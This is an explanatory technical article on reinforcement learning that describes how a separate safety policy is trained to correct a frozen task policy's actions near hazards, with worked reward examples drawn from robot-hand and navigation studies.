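# Training a Separate Safety Policy on Top of a Frozen Task Policy in Reinforcement Learning

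## Why train a separate safety policy instead of one safer policy?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a score for the result, and gradually learns to act in ways that score higher. Engineers use this method to teach robots to walk, fly and handle objects. An agent that has become good at its job may still do it dangerously. Since about 2020, several research groups have tried to fix this by leaving the trained agent unchanged and training a separate program to correct its actions near hazards.

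Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, trained a robot hand with 16 joints to move an object in its fingers to a target position and orientation. In tests on the real hand with a knife, a wineglass, a lightbulb and a rubber duck, it reached 95.2% of 1,200 targets but dropped the object 16 times, or about twice in every three sequences of 50 targets. Adding a separately trained program that adjusted the hand's movements reduced the drops to 4, and the hand still reached 91.5% of its targets.

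In a sense, the researchers had already trained the hand to hold on. Their scoring included a penalty for drops about as large as the credit for moving the object eight centimetres closer to its target, and a drop also ended the attempt. They could have raised the penalty, and a few terms will help explain why they chose not to.

### What the agent optimises

At every time step $t$ the agent observes a state, $s_t$, and chooses an action, $a_t$. For the hand, the state includes the joint angles and the position of the object, and the action is a small change to the target angle of each joint. A policy, $\pi$, is the rule that turns states into actions, nowadays usually a neural network. After each action the environment returns a reward, $r_t$, which is a single number. (The letters are standard; Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a recent textbook, uses the same ones.) Training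 tries to increase the return, the sum of all the rewards in an episode with later rewards counting for less:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At a common setting of 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

The return does not distinguish a safe path from a dangerous one unless the designer builds in that distinction. This requires another number from the environment, the hazard signal $h_t$, which is usually 1 if the agent is in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. For the hand, a state is unsafe when the object is more than 30 centimetres from the base of the hand, which means it has fallen.

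The constrained formulation keeps the two numbers apart. The agent must find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose accumulated hazard stays under a limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t h_t\Big] \le d$$

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed this as the standard way to state the problem. The limit applies to an average, so, leaving the discount aside, $d = 1$ permits an agent that spends one step in a hazard in every episode, and also one that has 99 clean episodes and then spends 100 steps in a hazard in the hundredth. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) points out that many robotics requirements are instead about probability, such as keeping the chance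 of a collision during an episode below a set level, and that the two kinds of limit are not equivalent. But a tight enough limit on the average also limits the probability. An agent that averages at most 0.05 unsafe steps per episode can have an unsafe step in at most 5% of its episodes.

### Why a single reward is hard to tune

Most practitioners start by subtracting a penalty from the task reward, which is simpler than imposing a constraint. They train the agent on $r_t - \lambda h_t$ and look for a value of $\lambda$ that works.

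Suppose that reaching a goal is worth 10 by a short route that crosses a hazard for one step, and 8 by a longer, clean route, because the agent arrives later. If each step in a hazard carries a penalty of $\lambda$, a fully trained agent will take the clean route only if $10 - \lambda$ is less than 8, so $\lambda$ must be more than 2. Now suppose that a beginner spends six steps in hazards whenever it heads for the goal. Its trip is worth at most $10 - 6\lambda$, which turns negative once $\lambda$ passes about 1.7, while standing still is worth 0. Any penalty large enough to make the trained agent careful therefore also teaches the beginner to stand still, which keeps it from learning to reach the goal safely. Real training is noisier than this, and agents do sometimes get through. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) describes how heavy penalties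 for early violations can trap agents in poor habits and keep them away from regions that are risky but rewarding.

The range of penalty weights that work can be narrow. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) trained agents to reach a goal while keeping a marker in view 90% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the task reward. All seven satisfied the requirement, and many of the agents also navigated well. The researchers then added a second requirement, to stay off forbidden terrain 99% of the time, and trained an agent for each of the 49 combinations of weights. Only two met both requirements and still did the task well. With a third requirement, not running out of energy, none of the 343 combinations met all three and still did the task well. Each combination seems to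 have had only one training run, so bad luck may account for some of the failures. Looking at a marker hardly interferes with reaching a goal, but staying off terrain that lies in the way interferes a great deal, and hazards are usually like the terrain.

In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) penalised simulated balls and spaceships for coming close to a wall. They kept the penalty on the scale of the task reward and tested six distances from the wall at which it could begin, with ten runs for each. At every distance, a significant share of episodes still ended in a violation. The best distance differed across the four tasks, and the researchers could find no trend. In the spaceship tasks, the penalty made results worse, with returns far below zero. They did not vary the penalty's size, so a larger one might have done better.

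Grbic and Risi (2021), in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, tuned the penalty for a single-reward baseline on two tasks that used the same simulator, agent and kind of hazard. The best penalty was 1 when the agent had to press buttons and 10 when it had to push a box.

A single reward can still work. Mestres and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot to squat without its base sinking below 40 centimetres. An ordinary algorithm with a well-chosen penalty was about as safe as their proposed constrained method and performed the task about as well. But they wrote that the right weight depended heavily on the task and that they saw no way to know it in advance. When they trained a drone to fly among obstacles, larger penalties made the ordinary algorithm's training unstable, though they acknowledged that more careful tuning might have helped. Large penalties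 cause such instability partly by making the estimates that guide learning noisier, as *CSPO* (2026) explains. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) adds that the smallest sufficient penalty depends on the reward function and the discount factor, among other settings, so changing any of them can mean having to search for the penalty again.

Lagrangian methods, a family of algorithms for the constrained formulation, automate much of that search by raising $\lambda$ while the agent is over its limit and lowering it while the agent is under. They are a serious option for anyone building a safe agent from scratch. But they still produce one policy that has learned the task and the caution together, so a new hazard or a stricter limit means training it again. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), who work on walking humanoids, make the same objection to building constraints into the reward. For the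 robot hand, Chuang and colleagues put retraining at 28 to 30 hours for most objects, compared with about four for the separate program.

### The recipe

The alternative splits the work in three steps.

1. Train a task policy, for the task alone or mainly for it.
2. Freeze it, so that no later training changes it.
3. Train a safety policy that can change or replace the task action, meaning the action that the frozen task policy proposes, before the robot executes it.

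The safety policy has a reward of its own. Papers differ in the details, but the generic form is

$$r = -H \times (\text{hazard signal}) - c \times (\text{size of the intervention})$$

An intervention is any step at which the safety policy makes the executed action differ from the task action. The hazard penalty $H$ is the reward the safety policy loses when the hazard signal is 1, and the action cost $c$ is a small penalty for intervening. *DESTA* (Mguni, Islam and colleagues, 2021) uses nearly this formula, with a fixed cost each time the safety policy takes over, so the "size" is either 1 or 0. In other versions, the cost grows with the size of the correction.

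The hazard penalty trains the safety policy to intervene, which it would never do with the action cost alone. The action cost discourages unnecessary intervention. Without it, the policy could often get a perfect score by holding the robot still forever, since a robot that never moves seldom enters a hazard. With both terms, the policy should intervene only where changing the action is likely to prevent enough harm to outweigh the action cost.

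The formula replaces the task reward with the action cost, though Grbic and Risi keep the task reward in theirs as a multiplier. The task policy can already do the job, so staying close to the task action is a reasonable substitute for doing the job well, as long as the task action is a good one. This changes the position of the beginner in the example above, because a safety policy that has learned nothing and does nothing leaves the robot as competent as before. A bad choice of $H$ and $c$ can still make the robot act unsafely or keep it from acting, but each attempt takes only a short training run and can't damage the task policy.

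The method needs a hazard signal during training. For some hazards this is easy, because a program can check whether an object has fallen or whether a robot is inside a marked zone. If nobody can write a check for a hazard, the safety policy can't learn to avoid it. The signal isn't needed in deployment, but the safety policy must observe enough to predict the hazard. The safety policy for the robot hand, for example, observes the joint angles, the object's position and the task action.

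A separate safety policy also needs somewhere to make mistakes. As Dalal and colleagues note, an agent that learns from penalties has to break the rules often enough for the penalties to have an effect. This usually happens in a simulator. Ray and colleagues observed in 2019 that most training took place in simulation, where safety concerns are minimal, but they expected the difficulty of simulating things like human behaviour to push more of it into the real world. Where that happens, the safety policy no longer has a safe place to make its mistakes.

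### Three meanings of "safe"

Papers on this subject use the word "safe" for three different periods, and a result for one period may have little bearing on the others.

The agent is not safe while the safety policy is training, and researchers may even want it to make mistakes. Grbic and Risi trained their task policy in an environment without hazards, then froze it and put it in one full of them. They expected it to collide often, which would give the safety policy plenty to learn from.

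A finished safety policy can protect a new task policy while it learns. Grbic and Risi built their instinct networks, safety policies that blend their own actions with the task policy's, for this purpose. Violations matter in this period because the learning may take place on real equipment and an untrained policy's actions are close to random. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023), Yang, Simão and colleagues train a "guide" policy in a controlled environment that permits violations and supplies a hazard signal but no task reward. Once the real task is known, violations are no longer acceptable, and the guide helps keep a "student" policy out of trouble while the student learns. The term "safe exploration" usually refers to safety during learning. Dalal and colleagues reported no violations during learning in their tests, using a correction calculated from a learned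 model of the hazard. They had fitted that model beforehand to 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task, which ended whenever the agent crossed a boundary, and their count of zero excludes any crossings in those episodes.

In deployment, learning has normally stopped, and the system is judged by how often it fails. An agent can do well by this measure even if it behaved dangerously during training. Yang, Simão and colleagues say that one popular Lagrangian method finds a safe policy only at the end of training. The robot hand's improvement from 16 drops to 4 is also a deployment result. Its safety policy was trained entirely in simulation, where dropping a wineglass does no damage. Like other learned safety policies, it comes without a guarantee.

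## How do two policies control one agent, and how is the second one trained?

At every time step, the frozen task policy proposes an action, the safety policy produces an output, and a fixed formula combines the two into the action the robot executes. The formula determines what the safety policy has to output, including which output leaves the task action unchanged.

### Blending, adding and switching

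Grbic and Risi blend the two actions. Their simulated agent is a point on a flat surface, and its action is a pair of numbers between −0.1 and 0.1, one for driving forwards or backwards and one for turning. The instinct network outputs an action of the same kind, $v$, and a weight, $m$, between 0 and 1. If $u$ is the task action, the agent executes

$$a = m\,u + (1-m)\,v$$

Suppose the task policy proposes 0.1, which is full speed forward, the instinct network outputs −0.1, and the weight on the task action is $m = 0.25$. The agent executes $0.25 \times 0.1 + 0.75 \times (-0.1) = -0.05$ and backs away at half speed. At $m = 1$ the agent executes the task action unchanged, and at $m = 0$ the instinct network has full control. A weighted average of two actions within the agent's range also stays within that range. The same weight applies to both driving and turning, so to slow the agent without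 changing its steering, the instinct network has to copy the task policy's turning value into its own action.

Chuang and colleagues add a correction instead. The robot hand's task action consists of 16 numbers between −1 and 1, one per joint, and the safety policy outputs a residual, $\delta$, with one number for each of them. The hand executes

$$a = \text{clip}(u + \delta,\; -1,\; 1)$$

where clip cuts any value outside the range back to the nearest limit. For a joint with a task action of 0.8, a residual of −0.5 gives 0.3, and a residual of 0.5 gives 1 rather than 1.3. In the tests on the real hand, the average correction was between 7% and 15% of the largest possible action, depending on the object and the sensors. The extra network added less than two milliseconds of computing to a control step that lasts 50.

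Many residual policies have a tighter limit on how much they can change the task action. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?*, study the form $a = u + \lambda\delta$, where $u$ is the task action, $\delta$ is the residual policy's correction, and $\lambda$ is typically about 0.1. If $\delta$ lies between −1 and 1, a task action of 0.8 can fall no lower than 0.7. This limit suits a policy that fine-tunes a movement, but a safety policy may need to reverse one. The hand's safety policy does not have this limit.

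The remaining option is to switch. A gate, $g$, picks one of the two actions and discards the other:

$$a = \begin{cases} u & \text{if } g = 0 \\ v & \text{if } g = 1 \end{cases}$$

With the numbers from the blending example, the agent executes either 0.1 or −0.1, never a value in between. In DESTA, the safety policy operates the gate. Other systems set the gate with a safety critic, a learned function that scores how safe an action is. Chuang and colleagues built such a system for comparison. The robot executes the task action if the critic's score is above zero, so it executes an action that scores 0.04, but a score of −0.01 hands control to a fallback policy. A tiny change in the score can therefore switch the robot to a very different action, and Chuang and colleagues list these sudden interventions as a drawback of the design.

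Switching is blending with $m$ restricted to 0 and 1, and any blend can be rewritten as a residual, because $m\,u + (1-m)\,v = u + (1-m)(v-u)$. In the example the equivalent residual is $0.75 \times (-0.2) = -0.15$. The three formulas differ more in how easily an untrained network can leave the task policy's action unchanged. A residual network does so from the first step if its outputs start at zero. In *Residual Policy Learning*, Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018) set the last layer's weights to zero so that a good initial policy would start out no worse. A blending network has to output $m = 1$, which is unlikely before training. The instinct network started from random weights, so it probably changed the task policy's actions a good deal before it learned when to leave them unchanged.

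### What freezing the task policy does

For the safety policy, the frozen task policy is part of the environment. Suppose a robot moves along a line, and its frozen task policy always proposes a step of +1 metre. If the safety policy outputs a residual of 0, the robot advances one metre, and if it outputs −1, the robot stays put. This is the same problem as controlling a robot on a conveyor belt that carries it one metre forward at every step.

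An environment's transition rule, $P(s' \mid s, a)$, gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Silver and colleagues noted that a fixed policy combined with an environment defines a new environment, with its own transition rule, in which the only action left to choose is the residual. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore learn the residual.

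The new rule is clearest with the task action written into the state. Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, use this version. In their experiments a person, or a simulated stand-in for one, flies a simulated spacecraft or quadrotor while a learned assistant adjusts the controls, so the person takes the place of the task policy. If $\pi$ is the task policy, the rule is

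$$P_{\text{new}}\big((s', u') \mid (s, u),\, \delta\big) = P(s' \mid s,\; u + \delta)\;\times\;\pi(u' \mid s')$$

The safety policy observes the state $s$ and the task action $u$, then chooses a correction $\delta$. The environment responds to the combined action $u + \delta$ by moving to $s'$, where the task policy proposes its next action, $u'$. For blending or switching, the corresponding formula replaces $u + \delta$. The physics and the frozen task policy $\pi$ stay the same while the safety policy trains.

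Some theoretical results require the base policy to stay frozen. *Bayesian Residual Policy Optimization* (2020), for example, trains a residual policy on top of an ensemble of expert policies. Its proof that the combined policy's expected return improves steadily from update to update holds only if the ensemble stays fixed.

When both policies learn at once, the safety policy's environment keeps changing. Suppose the safety policy has learned that −1 holds the robot still near a wall, and the task policy then learns to slow down there and propose only 0.2. A residual of −1 now drives the robot 0.8 metres backwards. The first factor in the transition rule describes only physics and remains correct, so a safety policy that observes the new proposal of 0.2 can learn to answer it with −0.2. The second factor has changed, so what the safety policy has learned about the task policy's next actions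 is out of date. An advantage of training both together is that the task policy can adapt to being corrected. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) gets some of that benefit by learning a safety filter first and then training task policies under it, so still only one policy learns at a time.

### What the safety policy observes

A safety policy needs the task action as an input because the right correction depends on it. If a joint should stay still, the correct residual is −0.8 when the task action is 0.8, and 0 when the task action is already 0. The residual network of Silver and colleagues received only the state. That can work when the task policy always takes the same action in the same state, because the network can learn to predict that action. It stops working if the task policy acts randomly, uses information that the safety policy lacks, or is later replaced by a different policy.

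Grbic and Risi changed their design for the last of these reasons. In their 2020 system, the instinct network developed together with the task policy and adapted to that policy's behavior near hazards, so it did not need the task action as an input. The 2021 version had to work with new, untrained task policies, so they added the proposed action to the instinct network's inputs.

The safety policy can also reuse what the task policy has learned. In *Residual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2021), the frozen policy had learned from demonstrations to act on visual input. The residual policy takes as input the frozen policy's proposed action, the robot's readings of its own body, and the activations of the frozen network's last hidden layer. Those activations carry visual information, so the residual policy does not have to learn to process images from scratch.

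It is harder to decide whether the safety policy should observe the goal. The robot hand's safety policy observes the hand, the object, the task action and a number that sets how heavily corrections are penalized, but not the task policy's target. Chuang and colleagues say the resulting loss of performance is to be expected, since the safety policy does not observe the goal and gets no reward for reaching it. The loss was largest at the tightest tolerance. With the object's position supplied by motion capture, the share of targets reached to within one centimetre and 0.2 radians fell from 75.6% to 67.2%, about twice the fall at the looser tolerance used for their headline figure.

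A related effect appeared when they swung the robot's arm while its hand spun a lightbulb. In three of ten trials at the harder of two positions, the safety policy kept the bulb in the hand but stopped it from turning. A policy with no information about the commanded spin can tell a useful rotation from a risky one only through the task action. Their tests of the safety policy's design covered the form of the correction penalty and the use of noise in training, so it is an open question how much it would have helped to show the policy the goal.

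Hiding the goal from the assistant can let it help with different tasks. Schaff and Walter trained their assistant only to prevent crashes while changing the pilot's controls as little as possible. The same assistant then helped pilots both to land between two flags and to fly to a target in mid-air. It needed no retraining for the change of task because it had never learned what either task required. They argue that constraints such as "do not collide" apply whatever the destination, so the assistant doesn't need to infer it. The goal is absent from the assistant's reward but still affects the dynamics, because the pilot's next few moves depend on where the pilot is heading. An assistant that can't observe this has to predict danger from the current state and control input.

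Some recent systems also give the residual policy the goal. *OmniXtreme* (2026), a controller for humanoid robots performing fast movements, gives its residual policy both the frozen policy's action and the movement the robot should be making. The residual policy can then fit its correction to the intended movement, but it depends on goals being specified in that one way.

Training the safety policy also involves a critic, a second network that predicts the future return and so indicates whether an outcome was better or worse than expected. The finished robot doesn't need the critic, so the critic can use information that exists only in the simulator. The inputs to the hand's critic included noise-free velocities and fingertip contacts. Chuang and colleagues then trained another version of the safety policy, which uses images from a depth camera, to imitate the first. This training took 1.8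 hours and made the motion-capture system unnecessary.

### The training loop

In pseudocode, with $z$ standing for whatever the safety policy outputs (a residual, a blending weight and an action, or a gate and an action), the procedure is:

```
freeze the task policy
initialise the safety policy, if possible so that it starts by doing nothing

repeat until training ends:
    for each step in a batch of episodes:
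        u = the task policy's mean action in state s       # no sampling
        z = a sample from the safety policy, given (s, u)  # exploration
        a = combine(u, z)                                  # blend, add or switch
        execute a; observe the next state s' and the hazard signal h
        r = safety reward, from h and the size of the intervention
        store (s, u, z, r, s')
    update the safety policy and its critic; leave the task policy alone

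at deployment: use the safety policy's mean output instead of a sample
```

Reinforcement learning needs some randomness so that the agent tries actions it would not otherwise take. Here, the safety policy provides it. Grbic and Risi had the frozen policy act deterministically while the instinct network sampled its outputs from a bell curve. Later, when the finished instinct network protected a new task policy, the new policy sampled its outputs and the instinct network acted deterministically.

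The method still works if the frozen policy samples its actions, because the probabilities it samples from do not change. Sampling does make outcomes vary for reasons unrelated to the safety policy's choices, but a safety policy trained without varied task actions may cope badly with unusual ones. Chuang and colleagues therefore added random noise to the hand's task actions during training, with a different strength in each episode. In simulation, removing the noise made no significant difference to safety or performance, at least with the task policy used in training, but they kept it to make the task actions more varied.

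Both groups trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a popular algorithm that limits how far the policy can change in one update and needs fresh data for every update. Grbic and Risi collected 216,000 steps per round for 300 rounds, or about 65 million steps. This is practical in a fast simulator, where the hand's first safety policy took two and a half hours to train on one graphics card. At the real hand's speed of 20 steps per second, collecting 65 million steps would take more than a month.

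### Why small corrections are hard to learn

Off-policy algorithms suit training on real hardware because they store past experience and reuse it many times. Ma and colleagues found two obstacles to using them with a frozen policy. Their experiments were all in simulation, with robot arms and hands doing tasks such as inserting a peg into a hole, and their residual policies learned to do the task better rather than more safely. A safety policy trained on top of a frozen task policy has the same structure and shares some of the difficulties.

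Their algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), uses a critic to score state-action pairs and updates the policy towards actions with higher scores, so inaccurate scores produce bad updates. When an agent learns from scratch, the policy and the critic start out equally poor and improve together. A residual policy starts alongside a competent frozen policy, but its critic starts with random scores. The critic's errors can then make a robot that was working well fail.

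The remedy was to run the frozen policy alone for 20,000 steps before any learning and save the resulting experience for training. Without this data, training failed completely on the peg task, which needs sub-millimetre precision, and was slower on the two easier tasks. To find out why, Ma and colleagues compared the critic's scores with the returns the frozen policy actually earned. The gap between them closed quickly and stayed small with the initial data, but without it the gap shrank briefly and then grew. Adding exploration to the initial data did not help, and adding random noise at every step made the peg task fail.

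Silver and colleagues had already run into this problem in 2018. They added a "burn-in" period in which only the critic trains, until its error falls below a threshold. Ma and colleagues tried the same idea and found that it did not help and often made learning slower. The results probably differ because Ma and colleagues used SAC, which adds a reward for random behaviour and a penalty for predictable behaviour. A residual policy that starts by doing nothing is almost perfectly predictable, so during burn-in the penalty far outweighed the task reward and the critic's scores fell to extreme negative values. The algorithm that Silver and colleagues used has no such term. Removing the term from SAC during burn-in prevented the extreme scores, but the critic then learned a different objective from the one used afterwards, and the benefit of burn-in disappeared.

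The other obstacle is that the corrections are small, and the critic receives only the combined action. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a task action of 0.8, residual outputs of 0.3 and −0.3 produce combined actions of 0.83 and 0.77, and the critic has to learn which is better. Ma and colleagues found that layer normalisation, a standard technique that rescales the signals inside a network to a common range, roughly doubled how strongly the critic's score responded to the residual. Without it, training failed almost entirely on the peg task at all four values of $\lambda$ they tried, from 0.05 to 0.4. Normalising the policy network as well brought no further gain. They report that *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies*, a concurrent project that ran on real humanoid robots, also found that normalising the critic helped.

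With both remedies, the method reached 90% success on the peg task about six times faster than the previous best residual method. Across six tasks, it learned about five times faster on average and reached similar final performance. With eight training runs for each setting, the results are convincing for policies that improve task performance.

They carry over to safety policies only in part. PPO's critic scores states rather than actions, so a small correction does not have to stand out in its input, and the scale problem does not arise in the same form. For off-policy training, the hand's average corrections of 7% to 15% are about as small as those Ma and colleagues studied, so normalising the critic looks like a sensible default.

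The initial data helps less with safety, because a good task policy seldom fails. In simulation, the hand's task policy dropped the rubber duck on 9.1% of its targets, with ten seconds allowed for each. At 20 steps per second, 20,000 steps cover about 100 targets and would contain roughly nine drops. At the drop rate measured on the real hand, they would contain one or two, which gives a critic very little to learn from about danger. The instinct network did not have this shortage because it was trained in a grid of 24 hazard zones, with only the starting point left clear.

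## What exactly is the safety policy rewarded for?

The recipe's generic reward, a hazard penalty plus an action cost, leaves the designer a lot of freedom. Grbic and Risi multiply the task reward by a hazard factor. Chuang and colleagues reward the robot hand's safety policy for every step that the object stays in the hand, without using the task reward or the hazard signal. The choice affects what the safety policy learns to do in awkward situations, such as when the only safe move is to retreat.

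### The instinct reward

At each step, the instinct network receives

$$r = (1 - hH) \times m \times r_{\text{task}} \times D$$

Here $h$ is the hazard signal, $m$ is the weight on the task action, and $r_{\text{task}}$ is how much closer the agent got to its goal during the step. $H$ and $D$ are constants, which Grbic and Risi set to 100 and 15 after a search.

When $m = 0.9$ and a step brings the agent 0.01 closer to the goal, the reward on clear ground is $0.9 \times 0.01 \times 15 = 0.135$, because the first factor is 1. In a hazard the first factor is −99, so the reward for the same step is −13.365, which cancels the reward from 99 such steps on clear ground.

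The weight $m$ acts as a penalty on intervening, because lowering it reduces the reward for progress. Lowering $m$ from 1 to 0.5 halves the reward for that safe step, from 0.15 to 0.075. The penalty is therefore large when the agent is moving quickly towards its goal and zero when it is making no progress, whereas DESTA uses a fixed penalty.

$D$ multiplies both the task reward and the hazard penalty, so it doesn't change the balance between them, although Grbic and Risi describe it as amplifying the contribution of the task reward. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), a theoretical paper on reward functions, points out that scaling every reward by the same positive constant never changes which policies are best. $D$ can still affect training, for instance by changing the size of the numbers the critic has to fit.

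The formula does what its designers wanted while the agent is moving towards the goal. When it moves away, $r_{\text{task}}$ is negative and the signs change:

| Situation | 0.01 closer to the goal | 0.01 further from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Clear ground, $m = 0.9$ | 0.135 | −0.135 |
| In a hazard, $m = 0.9$ | −13.365 | +13.365 |
| Anywhere, $m = 0$ | 0 | 0 |

When the agent moves away from the goal inside a hazard, its reward is the product of two negative numbers, which is large and positive. This is harmless when the agent has just touched the edge of a hazard straight ahead, because backing out is sensible. But an agent that has nearly crossed the hazard gets the same reward for reversing into the middle of it, and a large penalty for driving out the far side.

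The task policy normally pushes towards the goal, so the instinct network needs a low $m$ to reverse the agent. A low $m$ shrinks the reward, but reversing inside a hazard can still earn more than a safe step. In the earlier blending example, $m = 0.25$ made the agent back away at half speed. If full speed covers 0.01 per step, each step of backing away inside a hazard earns $99 \times 0.25 \times 0.005 \times 15$, or about 1.86, while a safe step at full speed with no intervention earns 0.15.

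The bottom row of the table shows a different problem. At $m = 0$ the reward is always zero, so a collision is not penalized. The instinct network could take full control, copy the task action and drive straight through a hazard. Suppose that the crossing takes 10 steps at full speed, and that a detour covering the same ground takes 15 steps at an average $m$ of 0.5. After 15 steps the detour has earned $15 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.75$. The crossing has earned nothing for ten steps and 0.15 for each of the next five, which is also 0.75. Neither total depends on $H$, so raising it would not make the detour more attractive. Standing still inside a hazard also carries no penalty at any $m$, because the formula multiplies by the agent's progress, which is zero, even though the environment counts each of those steps as a violation.

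These cases are inferred from the published formula, and the paper doesn't discuss them. The paper says the reward in a hazard is negative overall when $H$ exceeds 1, but that is true only if the agent is getting closer to the goal and $m$ is above 0. At one point the paper restricts $m$ to values strictly between 0 and 1, but the training procedure clips sampled values to the range from 0 to 1, so $m$ can be exactly 0. The code that Grbic and Risi released would show whether their training runs altered the formula, for instance by treating negative progress as zero.

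The finished network sharply reduced collisions when it protected new task policies, so training evidently did not end in these loopholes. Two features of the set-up probably helped. First, the frozen task policy heads for the goal, so most early steps in a hazard carried a heavy penalty. Second, the instinct network sampled its outputs during training, so even if its average $m$ is 0, about half of the samples land above 0, and the penalty applies on those steps.

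A simple fix would be to subtract the penalty instead of multiplying by it: $r = m \times r_{\text{task}} \times D - hH$. Each step in a hazard would then reduce the reward by $H$, whichever way the agent is moving and whichever policy is in control. Grbic and Risi use subtraction in the next stage, when a new task policy learns under the instinct network's protection. Even with this fix, when the agent has to retreat over clear ground, the network loses less reward the lower it sets $m$, so the penalty for intervening becomes a small incentive to intervene.

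### Rewarding survival

Chuang and colleagues adapted their design from ResSafe, a safety filter for humanoid robots that Qu, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2026. At its core, the ResSafe policy earns

$$r = 1 - \lambda \lVert\delta\rVert^2$$

at every step until the robot leaves the set of safe states, when the episode ends. Here $\delta$ is the residual, $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squares of its components, and $\lambda$ is the price of correcting.

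The hazard signal is missing from the formula because ending the episode takes its place. A robot that fails loses everything it would have earned afterwards. If it fails at step $T$, its return is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(1 - \lambda\lVert\delta_t\rVert^2\big) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \;-\; \gamma^T \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \;-\; \lambda \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \lVert\delta_t\rVert^2$$

The first term on the right is constant, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. The middle term is a one-time penalty of $1/(1-\gamma)$ at failure, discounted according to when the failure occurs. The last term is an action cost. This is the generic reward with $c = \lambda$ and $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when $\gamma$ is 0.99 and 200 when it is 0.995. If a designer leaves out the hazard penalty, the discount factor in effect sets it.

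The weakness of this reward is that it has no lower bound. Large corrections make it negative, and the policy can then stop the losses by ending the episode. *DERAIL* (2020), a collection of small diagnostic environments, includes a minimal version of this problem. An agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. The agent should keep alternating if every step earns +1 and end the episode at once if every step earns −1.

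A fully trained ResSafe policy can always earn 1 per step by outputting a correction of zero. During training, the policy can't reliably do this because it explores by adding random noise to its corrections. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 on each of the robot hand's 16 joints, and $\lambda = 0.5$. Then $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ averages at least $16 \times 0.25 = 4$, so the average reward is at most −1 per step. At −1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, holding the object indefinitely gives a discounted return of −100, while dropping it after ten steps gives about −10. Training would push this policy towards dropping the object quickly.

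One remedy is a termination penalty, an extra loss at the moment of failure. If the policy loses $b$ per step on average, the penalty must exceed $b/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 in this example, to make failing quickly worse than continuing. ResSafe (Chuang et al.) uses a large termination penalty for this purpose. But $b$ depends on the weight of the correction penalty, the number of joints and the amount of noise, so a termination penalty that works for one robot may be too small for another.

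*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) shows the same effect in a simulated pendulum that a controller has to balance upright. The controller incurred a cost at each step, and the attempt ended if the pendulum tipped too far. Ending attempts early removed some bad solutions but created a new one, in which the controller drove the pendulum past the limit to avoid further costs. Either a termination penalty or an alive bonus (a constant reward for each step before failure) fixed this. The paper instead recommends rewards between 0 and 1 because they don't require tuning a penalty or bonus, although the search for the best movement was slower with these rewards than with costs.

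An alive bonus also has to be the right size. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) tried bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a simulated two-legged walker and got the best results with 1. With no bonus, the algorithm struggled to find even a basic gait. With a bonus of 5, it collected the bonus and neglected the other parts of the reward.

For the robot hand, Chuang and colleagues replaced ResSafe's reward with one that is never negative:

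$$r = \frac{1}{1 + w\lVert\delta\rVert^2 / n}$$

Dividing by the number of joints, $n = 16$, makes the weight $w$ comparable across robots with different numbers of joints. With $w = 0.5$, a correction of 0.1 on every joint gives $1/(1 + 0.5 \times 0.01) = 0.995$, and a correction of 0.5 gives $1/(1 + 0.5 \times 0.25) = 0.889$. If the object falls, the episode ends with no further reward. The table compares this reward with the ResSafe formula, using $\lambda = 0.5/16$ so that both give the same penalty for small corrections.

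| Correction on every joint | $1 - \lambda\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ | $1/(1 + w\lVert\delta\rVert^2/n)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.889 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.333 |

The last row shows the correction that would move every joint from one limit to the other. Another step holding the object always increases the return, however large the corrections, so a policy can't gain by dropping the object. Chuang and colleagues therefore didn't need a termination penalty. They also left out ResSafe's penalty for abrupt changes in the action and its reward for keeping the humanoid's base steady.

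The bounded form also has a drawback. At $w = 0.5$, the added penalty for a slightly larger correction grows until corrections reach about 0.8 per joint and then shrinks, so a policy that is already overriding the task action heavily has less and less incentive to limit its corrections. This probably mattered little for the robot hand, whose corrections on the real robot averaged 0.15 or less.

The penalty squares the corrections, so a correction of 0.4 on a single joint is penalized as much as corrections of 0.1 on all sixteen. Chuang and colleagues also tried summing the absolute sizes of the corrections. With that version, in simulation with the rubber duck at $w = 0.5$, the hand reached only 21.7% of its targets at the looser tolerance, compared with 80.4% for squares. Both figures are averages over three training runs. The absolute version had a worse balance of safety and performance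 at every weight they tested.

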